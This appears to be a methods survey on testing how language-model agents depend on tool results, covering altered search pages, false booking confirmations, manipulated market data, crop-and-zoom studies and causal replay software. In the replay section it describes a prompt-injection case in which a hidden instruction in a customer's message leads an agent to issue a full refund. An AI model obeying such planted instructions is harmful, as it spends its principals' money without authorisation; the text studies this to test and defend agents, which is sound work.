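Suppose the tester changes the figure on a retrieved page from 9,984 to 12,400 and the agent still answers 9,984. The agent may have ignored the page, or it may have had a second source, such as an earlier search result that also gave 9,984. It may have had good reason to distrust the new figure, for instance because the page listed towns whose populations added up to 9,984. Or it may have believed 12,400 at first and found the right figure in a later search.

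The number 9,984 has to come from somewhere. An agent that neglects the page must have remembered the figure, guessed it or found it elsewhere, so neglect is never the whole explanation for a specific answer like this one. (A refund agent is different, because it can pay out of habit without any information.) A tester can therefore look for the source of the answer first, and then ask whether the agent was right to prefer it. The following steps do this:

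1. Check that the altered text reached the model. If it did not, the run says nothing about how the agent uses that result.
2. Search everything else the agent received for the original fact. If another result contains it, alter that result too and run the agent again. A changed answer now points to a second source.
3. Look for later tool calls that retrieved the original fact. If there are any, make the edit persist, so that repeated lookups return the altered value as well. A changed answer now points to recovery.
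4. Remove prior knowledge by using disguised names or questions that the agent cannot answer without evidence. If the agent starts to follow the altered result, it had probably preferred its memory.
5. Repeat the edited and the unedited continuations several times from the same point, and compare how often each answer appears.

Removing passages one at a time can miss a model's reliance on them, even on questions that supposedly require two sources. Jain and Vedam took 51 questions for which the model had received at least two of the passages that the benchmark lists as support. They removed each passage separately and then both together. In seven cases (13.7%), neither removal alone changed the answer, but removing both made it wrong. A tester who had removed only one passage at a time would have concluded that the model needed neither. One of these seven questions was about a book series,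 with one passage about *Animorphs* and another about *The Hork-Bajir Chronicles*.

*Don't Blindly Trust It* provides a comparison for the third step. It scores HotpotQA answers from 0 to 100 by how much their words overlap with those of the right answer. Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 with unaltered search results, 39.1 when only the first search returned a misleading page, and 9.5 when every search returned only misleading pages on related topics. Most of the model's apparent resistance to the first misleading page therefore came from the unaltered results that followed.

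To check what the agent already knew, a tester can also ask for its answer immediately before the tool call. *ToolGate* (2026) did this with agents that interpret images. In 309 cases, the agent had the right answer before the tool returned a wrong result, and in 43 of them (13.9%) it switched to a wrong answer. This method avoids a full rerun, but the answers before and after the tool call can still differ by chance.

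These steps cannot show whether an agent ignored the altered result or justifiably distrusted it, since it may be relying on memory in both cases. One way to tell is to vary how believable the altered result is. An agent that ignores the result should respond the same way to a credible error and an absurd one, while an agent that weighs it should reject the absurd one more often. Yang and colleagues have data of this kind from fourteen models. The models adopted a wrong answer from doctored search results in 68% of cases on average when it was easy to confuse with the right one, and in 12.6% when it was unrelated, such as "11" for the name of a chancellor. The models must therefore have taken in at least some of the results they rejected.

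### What 87.5% correct answers can show

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* reports on 3,175 altered runs, with three models and six kinds of edit. The agent still reached the right answer in 87.5% of the runs that the researchers judged. In 54.8% of the judged runs, it did so without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong, and in 32.7% it reached the right answer and acknowledged the error.

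The researchers call these successes recovery, which suggests that the agent first believed the altered result and later corrected itself. But an agent that succeeds without commenting on the altered result could equally have ignored it, relied on a second source, or distrusted it without saying so. The 87.5% therefore doesn't measure how often agents ignored the result or how often they corrected a false belief.

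Several features of the design tend to raise the figure. All the runs used questions that the agent had already answered correctly, which favours questions it finds easy and may be able to answer from memory. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, GPT-4o scored 65.8 on HotpotQA with unaltered searches and 52.7 with no evidence, so most of its score did not require the searches. Tool results after the edit were also unaltered, which gave agents a chance to find the right fact again. The figure also averages across edits that were easy and hard to notice. Agents often noticed missing or obviously irrelevant evidence but usually did not notice wrong evidence that was fluently written.

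The figure also needs a rerun baseline, since some unedited continuations from the same points might have ended in a wrong answer too.

The same doubts apply to differences between models. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94–98% of cases, depending on the condition, and Llama-3.3-70B in 71–78%. GPT-4.1 may be better at revising its beliefs, or it may know more of the answers. Running both models on the same questions without evidence would help distinguish these explanations.

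The study establishes that one wrong result seldom ruins a run of this kind when the agent already knows how to solve the task and can keep searching.

### Whether the contradicting evidence arrived in time

*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, giving each agent only tasks it could solve when no fault was introduced. In one of the four faults, the agent asks a tool to change a flight reservation, and the tool reports success but leaves the reservation unchanged. The agent can discover this by reading the reservation again. Because an agent cannot neglect a correction it never saw, the study recorded when the contradicting evidence appeared in each run.

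For every run, He and colleagues identified two moments. TE is when valid contradicting evidence has entered the text the agent receives. TS is when the agent first uses the fact in question, for example by telling the customer that the flight has changed. The evidence came in time if TE < TS. Valid evidence must be at least as authoritative as the faulty result, concern the same item and the same state of that item, come from a source that the fault did not alter, and be enough to contradict the false claim given what the agent knows.

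Agents relied on the false confirmation in 101 of 141 runs. Contradicting evidence arrived in time in 17 of these runs, too late in 27, and never in 57. Agents therefore relied on the confirmation despite contrary evidence in at most 17 runs. In the other 84, they over-relied on it, since they could have checked it first.

Agents that saw the unchanged reservation in time relied on the false confirmation in 17 of 57 runs, compared with all 84 runs in which agents did not see it in time. Seeing the evidence seems to have helped a great deal, but He and colleagues caution that such comparisons are descriptive, since an agent that checks its work may also be more careful in other ways. They tested the effect more directly by altering the stored record to agree with the false confirmation. Reliance rose from 47 to all 56 of the paired runs, which suggests that the true record had prevented reliance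 in some of them.

Models differ widely in whether they check the reservation. GPT-5.6-luna read it in time in all 29 of its runs and relied on the false confirmation once. DeepSeek-v4-pro never saw the contradicting record in 30 runs, while GPT-5.6-terra usually saw it only after relying on the confirmation. DeepSeek and Terra both failed every time, so failure rates alone would not show this difference. The interface also affects whether agents check. After He and colleagues removed a cue that prompted agents to read the reservation back, no agent saw the evidence in time, and failures rose from 76 to 115 out of 115.

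For another fault, He and colleagues moved the return date of a round trip to before the outbound flight. Both dates appeared in the same tool result, so the agents had the contradicting evidence from the start and only had to compare the two dates. All 149 runs relied on the impossible date.

A correct statement at the end of a run can conceal an earlier error. Of the 27 agents that saw the reservation record too late, 26 no longer endorsed the false claim by the end. A tester who read only the last message would think these agents had recovered, although they had already acted on the false confirmation or repeated it to the customer. Of the 17 that saw the record in time but relied on the confirmation anyway, 14 still endorsed it at the end. He and colleagues therefore distinguish prevention (the agent never relies on the error), revision (it stops believing the error) and repair (it undoes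 the consequences). Their data on final statements can show revision but not repair.

Automated log analysis does not yet replace doing this work by hand. Two methods were best at recognising reliance across all the faults. One found the exact point where reliance began in only 45 of 88 runs. The other, a language model judge given a description of the fault, wrongly reported reliance in 16 of 20 runs where the agent encountered a fault but did not rely on it.

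### Error messages and quiet errors

Kraishan measured how often agents notice a faulty result. Six models worked on 24 multi-step tasks, such as managing files, trading shares and booking travel. Each faulty trial had a single fault, and later calls worked normally. Three kinds of fault (a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter) produced an error message. The fourth returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number shifted by 20–60% or a list with one item missing.

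A language model judge then assessed whether the agent's next message treated the result as a problem. Agents did so in 91.3% of trials with an error message and 58.8% of trials with a quiet wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of comparable trials where the tool had worked, so the raw rates overstate how often agents detected real errors. Subtracting these false alarms leaves 64.5 points for error messages and 32 points for quiet wrong values. The three faults that produced error messages had nearly identical rates although they call for different responses, which suggests that agents were reacting to the error message itself. The judge agreed with a human coder in 86% of cases. An agent that noticed a problem but didn't mention it was counted as having missed it.

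Two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task left the files, accounts and bookings in the same state only 63.3% of the time. When a tool quietly returned a wrong value, the final state matched that of a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, so the roughly 40% of runs that differed can't be read as a failure rate. Agreement also stayed close to the 63.3% baseline after timeouts and renamed parameters. Only a missing tool clearly lowered agreement, to 39.9%.

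The agents may not have ignored the quiet errors. A wrong number can change what an agent tells the user without changing any file or booking, and Kraishan's measure of damage covers only changes to files and bookings. A change in the agent's next action also doesn't prove that it noticed the error. Reasoning models, which write out extended reasoning before they act, changed course 10 points more often after a fault than their ordinary counterparts, but treated the fault as a problem 9 points less often.

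### Agents that depend too much on their tools

In other experiments, agents depended strongly on observations that they would have done better to question. *AgentDrift* (Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2026) replayed investment conversations with seven models, once with unaltered market data and once with manipulated data. The manipulation reversed the risk scores, so a speculative share with the top score of 5 appeared as a 1. It also distorted other figures and added misleading headlines. With the manipulated data, the agents recommended products that were too risky for the customer in 65–93% of turns, depending on the model. With the unaltered data, the range was 46–78%, which was high partly because the agents had only about ten shares to choose from. No agent explicitly questioned the data in any of the 1,563 manipulated turns.

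The manipulation affected which shares the agents recommended, but a standard measure of recommendation quality barely changed because experts had rated many risky and safe shares about equally. An evaluator who looked only at that score would have concluded that the manipulation had no effect. Wu and colleagues describe their manipulation as deliberately extreme, but misleading headlines alone also changed the recommendations.

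*Don't Blindly Trust It* also compares misleading results with no evidence, in an otherwise identical loop. The HotpotQA rows use the overlap score, and the other rows give the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and task | Honest results | No evidence | Misleading results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o, HotpotQA | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, checking factual claims | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
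| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic problems | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

In every row, the agent would have done better with no evidence than with misleading evidence. But the low scores do not prove that it believed what it read. GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its 8 permitted steps when search results were misleading, so many runs may have reached the limit while it was still looking for something better. An agent that rejects every page and runs out of steps scores as badly as one that believes them all. The arithmetic result is easier to interpret because the calculator returned a specific wrong number, typically about 10% off, and repeated it whenever the agent entered the same expression. Both models date from 2024, so the exact scores are weak evidence about current models.

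Tools also make mistakes on their own. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RSure-Agent*, analysed 1,229 runs by agents that interpret satellite and aerial images. In one example, a tool had to outline small vehicles and measure their area. Its outline included a swimming pool and gave an area of 507 square metres, while the corrected outline gave 34. The tool had run normally, so it gave no error message.

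Liu and colleagues calculated three rates for each of three benchmarks. The dependence rate is the share of tasks in which the agent's later reasoning used a tool result. The error rate is the share of those tasks in which the tool ran normally but returned a wrong result. The propagation rate is the share of tasks with such an error in which the agent accepted the wrong result and gave a matching wrong answer.

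| Benchmark | Dependence rate | Error rate | Propagation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EarthBench | 88.7% | 22.7% | 82.0% |
| ThinkGeo | 91.7% | 41.3% | 91.5% |
| TerraLogic | 88.1% | 39.8% | 93.2% |

Multiplying the last two columns shows that a tool error reached the final answer in about 19% of the tool-using tasks on EarthBench and 37–38% on the other two. The "dependence rate" is based on visible use in the log, so it does not meet the counterfactual definition. The propagation rate is better evidence of dependence, because a wrong answer that matches a wrong measurement is unlikely to be a coincidence. Some of this dependence may not have been over-reliance. An agent can inspect the image and see that an outline covers a swimming pool, but it may have no independent way to check a complicated measurement.

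### How one model can neglect one result and accept another

Claude Sonnet 5 followed the altered gene data in only 52% of Zhang and Li's runs. In the airline test by He and colleagues, it relied on the impossible return date in all 30 runs. The harnesses and tasks differed, but the contrast makes it hard to say that the model generally relies on altered tool results or generally disregards them.

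The form of the result probably explains part of the difference. A reservation directly states the return date, and a doctored search result directly states the wrong answer. The gene file contains only measurements, so the agent has to work out an answer from them, and that answer may contradict what it expects. No experiment has yet presented the same fact to the same agent in both forms, so this is a conjecture.

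Knowing the correct answer does not reliably protect an agent from a wrong tool result. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that tool results can help a model whose own answer is weak, but can also replace a strong, correct answer. In the study by Yang and colleagues, plausible but wrong search results displaced 56% of the correct answers that models could give without the tool.

How the information arrives also makes a difference. Yang and colleagues gave six models the same wrong numbers, either as the output of a program the model had run or in a message from the user. The models adopted the numbers in 40% of cases when they came from the program and in 2% when they came from the user. With search results there was almost no such gap (75% and 77%), so the effect may be specific to computation. The two conditions also differed in whether the model could use tools, which complicates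 the comparison.

An agent can notice a conflict and still accept the wrong result. Yang and colleagues read the reasoning of two Qwen models in runs where the models had adopted a wrong number from a program. The models mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of these runs, and wrote down the correct value in 73% and 64%, but still gave the user the wrong one. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, expressions of doubt after the first search were also more common in runs that later failed.

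These differences limit what we can learn from any single kind of edit. An agent that ignored all its tools but already knew the answers would pass every test that uses false tool results. So when Yang and colleagues compare ways of making agents more sceptical, they also measure how accurate the agents remain when the tool is right.

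## Separating the effect of the tool call from the effect of its result

Developers usually measure how much a tool helps by running an agent with and without it. If accuracy rises, the gain may come from the information the tool returned, but making the call can also change the answer. The model writes extra reasoning around a call, and it may commit to a guess in order to decide where to look. Patients can similarly feel better just from taking a pill, so drug trials compare the drug with an inert pill. The equivalent for an agent is a run in which it makes the call and gets back nothing useful.

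### Direct and indirect effects

Mediation analysis splits a causal effect among the routes that carry it. For an agent, the main route is

task → tool call → observation → answer

The observation is the *mediator* because it passes the effect of the call on to the answer. The model can also bypass the observation by answering from the task and what it already knows, and making the call can influence the answer regardless of what the tool returns.

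Let Y(u, o) be the agent's accuracy when its history contains u and o. Here u is 1 if the agent made the call and 0 if it did not, and o is either the tool's real result or an empty one that carries no information. Then

total effect = Y(1, real) − Y(0, empty)

natural direct effect = Y(1, empty) − Y(0, empty)

natural indirect effect = Y(0, real) − Y(0, empty)

The total effect is the difference between having the tool and not having it. The direct effect is the effect of making the call while keeping the observation as it would have been without the call. The indirect effect is the effect of supplying the content of the result without making the call. Robins and Greenland introduced these ideas in 1992, and Judea Pearl gave them their counterfactual form in 2001, as Mahale (2026) recounts in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*.

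The direct and indirect effects add up to the total only if the result is worth the same with the call as without it. If it is not, the call and the result *interact*. Another version of the indirect effect avoids this problem by measuring the result's contribution when the call is present:

indirect effect given the call = Y(1, real) − Y(1, empty)

This version and the direct effect always add up to the total effect, because Y(1, empty) cancels. This version is also the easier one to measure, since real results normally follow tool calls.

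Suppose an agent answers 60% of questions correctly without a tool and 72% with it. When the tester lets the agent call the tool but returns an uninformative result each time, accuracy is 70%.

| Call | Result | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| no | none | 0.60 |
| yes | uninformative | 0.70 |
| yes | real | 0.72 |

The total effect is 0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12. Making the call accounts for 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10 of it, and the content of the result accounts for 0.72 − 0.70 = 0.02. A benchmark that reported the full 0.12 as the value of the retrieved information would overstate that value sixfold.

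Suppose the tester also pastes the real result into the prompt without any call, and accuracy is 65%. The natural indirect effect is then 0.05. Adding the direct effect of 0.10 gives 0.15, which is more than the total effect of 0.12. The sum is larger because either the call or the result alone would fix some questions, and those questions count toward both effects but only once toward the total.

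Researchers who study people can rarely set a mediator directly, so they must assume that nothing else influences both the mediator and the outcome. Here the mediator is the tool's result, and a tester who controls the harness can avoid that assumption by choosing what the tool returns. But a tool returns nothing when the agent doesn't call it, so the tester has to invent the "empty" result, and that choice can matter a lot.

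### Agents that zoom into images

The fullest application of this method so far is to agents that answer questions about detailed photographs. The agent names a region of the image, and a crop-and-zoom tool returns an enlarged view. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) drew the causal graph above for this task. They used the term "action-induced shortcut" for the path that runs from the call to the answer without passing through the crop. For example, asking to zoom in on an object might make the model more confident in its existing guess about that object.

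They tested six models on five benchmarks with interventions at three scales. The policy-level intervention compares the agent with the same model under a prompt that offers no tool. The trajectory-level intervention replaces every crop during the run with a crop of the same shape from a random part of the same image. The agent sees these wrong crops as it goes and can react to them. On V*, a benchmark of 191 questions about small details, accuracy was as follows (in per cent):

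| Model | No tool | Real crops | Random crops | Random crops, forced to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | not run |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 | not run |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 | not run |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 73.0 |

The tool helped modestly on V*. On other benchmarks, its effect ranged from a gain of 21.3 percentage points for Mini-o3 on VisualProbe, which is harder, to a loss of 3.7 points for Qwen3-VL-8B on MME-RealWorld-Lite.

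DeepEyes made about one call per question and did just as well with random crops as with real ones. Thyme's result was similar, but it is much weaker evidence that the content of the crops doesn't matter. Thyme made only about one call for every ten questions, so most questions had no crop to replace.

Mini-o3 and the two Qwen models did far worse with random crops, but losing useful evidence was only part of the reason. The models often detected that the crop did not match their request and tried again. Many runs reached the limit of 12 calls without an answer, including 84.8% of Mini-o3's runs. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the test and forced an answer at the limit. This removed most of the drop for the Qwen models, though all three models stayed well below their normal accuracy.

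With forced answers, the formulas give Qwen3-VL-8B a direct effect of 73.0 − 84.2 = −11.2 points and an indirect effect, given the call, of 91.1 − 73.0 = +18.1 points, for a total gain of 6.9. The negative direct effect doesn't mean that zooming in harms the model by itself. The random crop that replaces the real result is misleading as well as uninformative, so it causes some of the harm. When Wang and colleagues returned a black image instead, without forcing an answer, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 61.8% rather than 30.4%. In one such run, the model attributed the black image to a technical fault and answered from the original photograph.

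### The contribution of a single crop

The step-level intervention replaces one crop and leaves the history before it unchanged. Wang and colleagues stop the run at that point, add the marker that opens the model's answer, and read the probability that the model gives each option. They calculate the gap between the right option and the strongest wrong one:

g = P(right option) − P(strongest wrong option)

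Comparing g after the real crop with g after a random crop gives what they call *visual evidence gain*:

visual evidence gain = g(real crop) − g(random crop)

The call is the same in both cases, so its direct effect cancels, and the difference estimates the indirect effect given the call. They average over three random crops each time. The table shows how much g rose on V* from its value before the call.

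| Model | Rise after the real crop | Rise after a random crop | Visual evidence gain | Calls with almost no gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.412 | 0.359 | 0.053 | 81% |
| Mini-o3 | 0.113 | 0.051 | 0.063 | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.198 | 56% |

DeepEyes's confidence in the right answer was much higher after a tool call, but 87% of that increase also occurred when the crop showed the wrong part of the image. For Qwen3-VL-8B, almost all of the increase came from the crop's content. These averages varied little across four random seeds for Mini-o3 and Qwen3-VL-8B.

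A crop can also contribute nothing because the model's confidence is already high. In 64% of Qwen3-VL-8B's calls, g was above 0.95 beforehand, which left almost no room for improvement. In the other calls, the average gain was 0.55. Qwen3-VL-8B therefore used crops well when it needed them but also requested many it did not need.

Wang and colleagues then used these measurements to sort the V* runs into groups. They label a run *calling without looking* if g was above 0.95 before the first call, or if no crop in the run produced a gain of at least 0.01. They label it *looking without planning* if some crop helped but the agent either kept calling after g had passed 0.95 or used up its calls. Runs that called the tool and avoided both faults are *calibrated*. Calibrated runs made up 8% of the total for DeepEyes, 21% for Qwen3-VL-8B, 24% for Qwen3-VL-4B and 45% for Mini-o3. They contributed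 7.6 points to Qwen3-VL-8B's gain, which was only 6.9 points overall because other groups lost points. For Mini-o3, they contributed 3.3 of the 5.5 points gained. The "illusion" in the paper's title is that an average gain suggests effective tool use is widespread, when a minority of runs produces most of the gain.

The label "calling without looking" can include runs in which the model did look. A model that already favours the right answer and zooms in to confirm it may well have looked. A random crop acts as a withdrawal, so the test cannot show whether the model would have followed a flip. The rule also counts only gains towards the right answer. In Qwen3-VL-8B runs that ended with a wrong answer, even the most helpful crop had an average gain of −0.43. Such crops had a large effect in the wrong direction, but the rule still labels runs like these "calling without looking". The calibrated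 group, by definition, contains only runs where a crop moved the model towards the right answer, so the finding that the benefit appears in this group is partly built into the rule.

Some independent evidence supports the distinction. In about 58% of the runs labelled as calling without looking, the model had stated its final answer before making the call, compared with about 28% of calibrated runs.

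### Supplying only the call or only the result

Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, tested the effect of calling a tool separately from the effect of its result. The two agents they studied, Thyme and DeepEyesV2 (a successor to DeepEyes), write and run code to process images or do calculations. In one example, an agent asked what a glove in a photograph is made of writes code that only reloads and displays the original image, and then answers. A model that reasons only in text, without tools, answers the same question correctly on its first try.

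Two conditions edited the history of a finished run. *Format only* kept the agent's call and replaced the result with an empty placeholder, while *result only* deleted the call and kept the result. The model then wrote a new final answer from the edited history. Each agent also ran with a prompt that forbade code. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each condition and the normal run were both right or both wrong.

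| Tasks | DeepEyesV2: no tool | Format only | Result only | Thyme: no tool | Format only | Result only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-world images | 82.9 | 90.0 | 82.8 | 92.4 | 99.2 | 99.4 |
| Reading text | 90.7 | 93.9 | 92.8 | 95.9 | 96.5 | 99.0 |
| Charts | 83.3 | 90.8 | 85.8 | 93.0 | 95.9 | 96.3 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 76.8 | 82.9 | 77.7 | 84.8 | 88.8 | 89.6 |

DeepEyesV2's behaviour stayed closer to normal when it kept the call and lost the result than when it kept the result and lost the call. Thyme showed the opposite pattern, but the two conditions differed by less than one point on three of the four kinds of task. Thyme also seldom used its tool, and on charts Guo and colleagues had only 16 tool-using runs to analyse for it, against 7,499 for DeepEyesV2. Neither edit changes a run without a tool call, so Thyme's high agreement with its normal behaviour probably comes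 largely from such runs.

DeepEyesV2's call format shows a larger increase in agreement, but the format may not explain all of it. Both edited conditions start from the agent's original run, so they can preserve reasoning the agent had already written, whereas the no-tool condition starts again under a different prompt.

Guo and colleagues also measured how many of the problems each agent solved with tools could be solved without them. They compared each agent with its own no-tool version and with a separate model trained to reason only in text. At least one of the two solved 93.2% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 had solved with tools, and 96.0% of those Thyme had solved with tools. Because a problem counted if either alternative solved it, these figures are upper limits on the share that either one solved alone.

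Making a call can also lower accuracy, which the result then has to make up for. *Are Tools All We Need?* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on school arithmetic problems with distracting sentences added. It measured accuracy under four conditions: ordinary written reasoning, the format of a tool call without any tool, calls that returned a meaningless stub, and calls to a real calculator. Qwen3-4B scored 85.4%, 84.8%, 30.6% and 52.1%, respectively. Making calls therefore lowered accuracy by 54.2 points, and the real results recovered only 21.4. The stub may account for part of the drop, since an agent that relies on a calculator and gets nothing back is worse off than one that never had a calculator. On HotpotQA, the larger Qwen3-32B lost less than 2 points from making calls and gained about 1 from their results.

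Merely describing a tool can lower accuracy too. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, gave two vision models the instructions for a zoom tool but did not let them use it. Average accuracy fell from 48.4% to 42.6% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 53.0% to 40.0% for Qwen3-VL. With the tool switched on, Qwen3-VL scored 61.2%, which is 8.2 points above its score with the no-tool prompt and 21.2 points above its score with the instructions alone. Ma and colleagues use the no-tool prompt as their baseline because the other comparison would count recovery from an artificial handicap as a benefit of the tool.

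### Masking the evidence in a chest X-ray

A tester can also try to remove the evidence from the source rather than from the tool's output. In *Learning to Seek Evidence*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) built an agent that estimates the probability that a chest X-ray shows a given condition, such as a collapsed lung. The agent can consult a tool that returns a score and sometimes a region of the image. In the 77 cases where the agent had adopted evidence, they masked the region and ran the agent again. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth, worsened from 0.441 to 0.470. Huang and colleagues conclude that the evidence was causally integral to the decision.

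The test supports a weaker conclusion. Masking changes the X-ray itself, which the model sees along with the tool's output, so the damage could have affected the answer directly rather than through the tool. There was also no comparison with masking a random region in these 77 cases, and no confidence interval for the change of 0.029. The masked region may not have produced the evidence the agent used, because this version of the agent drew on a score that Huang and colleagues describe elsewhere as non-visual. The agent's predictions were also poor, since always answering 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25.

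After the agent consults the tool, the software replaces the agent's estimate with a weighted average of that estimate and the tool's score, so a different score gives a different estimate. This follows from the agent's design and needs no experiment, but it is uncertain whether the score depends on the region. When Huang and colleagues masked the tool's chosen region and ran the tool alone, its score did not fall, because the tool picked the next most promising region.

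### Long runs and later decisions

In a run with many steps, a changed observation can lead to new searches, which return new observations. A tester can let the agent make all its later decisions again, which measures everything that follows from the change. Or the tester can *pin* the later actions, making the agent repeat its original ones, which isolates the effect that does not pass through those actions. The two results can differ greatly. With random crops, Mini-o3's average number of calls rose from 2.1 to 9.1, and the later calls caused much of the harm.

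*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) provides software for the approach in which the agent decides again. In its example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. To find out which step mattered, the software restores the exact state before a step, changes something and continues the run many times. It can replace an observation, force an action, edit the history or swap the model. It can also redraw the action by asking the same model to decide again from the same state. Because the model's choices are partly random, the software compares the proportions of bad outcomes, with confidence intervals, instead of two single runs.

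Resampling an early step also resamples every later step. An irrelevant first step can therefore appear to matter, because the decisive step after it may come out differently. To address this, Shah looks for the *point of commitment*, the latest step at which deciding again still clearly changes the outcome.

Mahale's remedy is for the tester to record the random draw behind each step of the original run and reuse those draws after the edit, so that a later decision changes only if the edit affects it. Mahale illustrates this with an artificial four-step run in which each step has the value 0 or 1. Steps 0 and 2 are coin flips that affect nothing. Step 1 is a retrieval, and step 3 is a tool call that copies the retrieved value 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of steps 1 and 3. Both were 1 in the original run, so the outcome was 1. The table shows the average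 change in the outcome when a tester redraws one step.

| Redrawn step | Later steps use new random draws | Later steps share the original draws | Later actions pinned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (irrelevant) | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (retrieval) | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 2 (irrelevant) | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (tool call) | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With new random draws, the irrelevant step 0 looks exactly as important as the retrieval. Sharing the draws removes this error. Pinning then splits the retrieval's effect into two parts. If step 3 is pinned at 1 while the retrieved value is redrawn, the outcome averages 0.75, so the direct effect is −0.25. The remaining −0.25 passes through the tool call. The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier examples, although the mediator here is a later action rather than the content of a result.

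Even with shared draws, an effect of zero does not prove that a step did nothing. In about one run in ten, the recorded draw makes step 3 reverse the retrieved value. Steps 1 and 3 then always have opposite values, and the outcome is 0.5 whatever the retrieval returns. The retrieval still has a direct effect of size 0.25, but the effect through the tool call cancels it.

The two remedies can also give different answers. Over 60 versions of this run, Shah's rule always picked the tool call, while under shared draws the retrieval had the largest effect in 52. Mahale treats both answers as legitimate, because Shah's rule finds the step after which the outcome was fixed, and the shared-draws measure finds the step whose own choice made the difference.

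Sharing random numbers is harder with a real language model. Once two histories differ, the model assigns different probabilities to its next words, so the same random draw can select different words. In Mahale's simulations, when the probabilities differed by 18%, a method designed to maximise agreement chose the same word 82% of the time. Reusing the draw did so at most 63% of the time with a vocabulary of 32 words, and as little as 0.4% of the time with 100,000. The servers that run models also add variation. Mahale cites a test by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 supposedly deterministic runs of one prompt produced 80 different answers. A tester therefore needs a rerun baseline here too, and should ignore any effect smaller than that baseline. Shah and Mahale both checked their estimates only against artificial runs with known causes, so we don't yet know how accurate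 the estimates are for real agents.

### When the decomposition can mislead

Pinning can create a history that the agent would rarely produce. In Mahale's example, the direct effect of the retrieval depends on cases where the retrieved value changes to 0 but step 3 stays at 1. The agent would do that only 10% of the time. A similar problem arises if a tester changes the crops in a recorded run but keeps the agent's original reasoning. Wang and colleagues rejected that design because the reasoning after each crop can reveal what the real crop showed. Replaying only the calls avoids this, but then the agent cannot react to what it sees. They instead corrupted the crops during a live run, so the measured effect combines the loss of evidence with the agent's attempts to get a better crop.

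Results that appear without a call are also unfamiliar to a model trained to read them after one. On MathVerse, a benchmark of mathematics problems with diagrams, DeepEyesV2 scored 48.6% with tools forbidden, 48.0% with only the call, 40.2% with only the result and 52.2% with both. By the natural definition, which here compares the result alone with no tools, the result lowered accuracy by 8.4 points. Measured with the call present, it raised accuracy by 4.2 points. The interaction, which is the 12.6-point difference between these estimates, is far larger than the total gain of 3.6 points, so a single figure for "the effect of the result" would be meaningless here. The model may need the call to understand what the result refers to.

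Interactions between steps cause a similar problem in long runs. If a failure occurs only when two steps both go wrong, fixing either one prevents it, so testing them one at a time assigns full blame to each. Shah's software can instead average a step's contribution over many combinations of the other steps, a method called the Shapley value. In an artificial run with this kind of failure, the two responsible steps scored 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant third step scored about zero.

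An average effect near zero can also hide large effects on individual questions. Among questions where DeepEyesV2 called a tool, it alone was right on 9.3%, and the no-tool version alone was right on 9.4%. The net effect was almost zero, but having the tool may have changed the outcome of nearly one question in five, though some of those changes would also occur between two identical runs. The effects of a result's content can cancel in the same way. On HR-Bench-4K, another benchmark of detailed photographs, Qwen3-VL-8B's visual evidence gain averaged only 0.036, with +0.099 in runs that ended correctly and −0.150 in runs that did not. In the invented example at the start of this section, a content effect of 0.02 could mean that results corrected 2% of answers and spoiled none, or that they corrected 12% and spoiled 10%. Testers therefore need to report gains and losses separately.

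Cancellation also makes it risky to report the indirect effect as a share of the total. Mahale gives a case where a direct effect of −0.10 and an indirect effect of +0.40 add up to +0.30, so the indirect effect would be reported as 133% of the total.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internal computation can also apply mediation analysis to it. One method, *activation patching*, copies an internal value from one run of the model into another. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If copying a value from the first run into the second moves the model's answer from Rome towards Paris, that value contained information about the place. To separate the effect of an agent's tool call from the effect of its result, a researcher could patch the values at the words of the result and, separately, the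 values at the words of the call.

The closest published work mostly addresses related questions. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) identifies an internal direction that triggers or suppresses a tool call, but does not address what the model does with the result. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) examines internal signals that show which tool calls depend on earlier ones. Patching these signals in Qwen3-32B changed what a separate classifier could read from the model but did not change the agent's next call, so a model can evidently contain information that does not control that decision.

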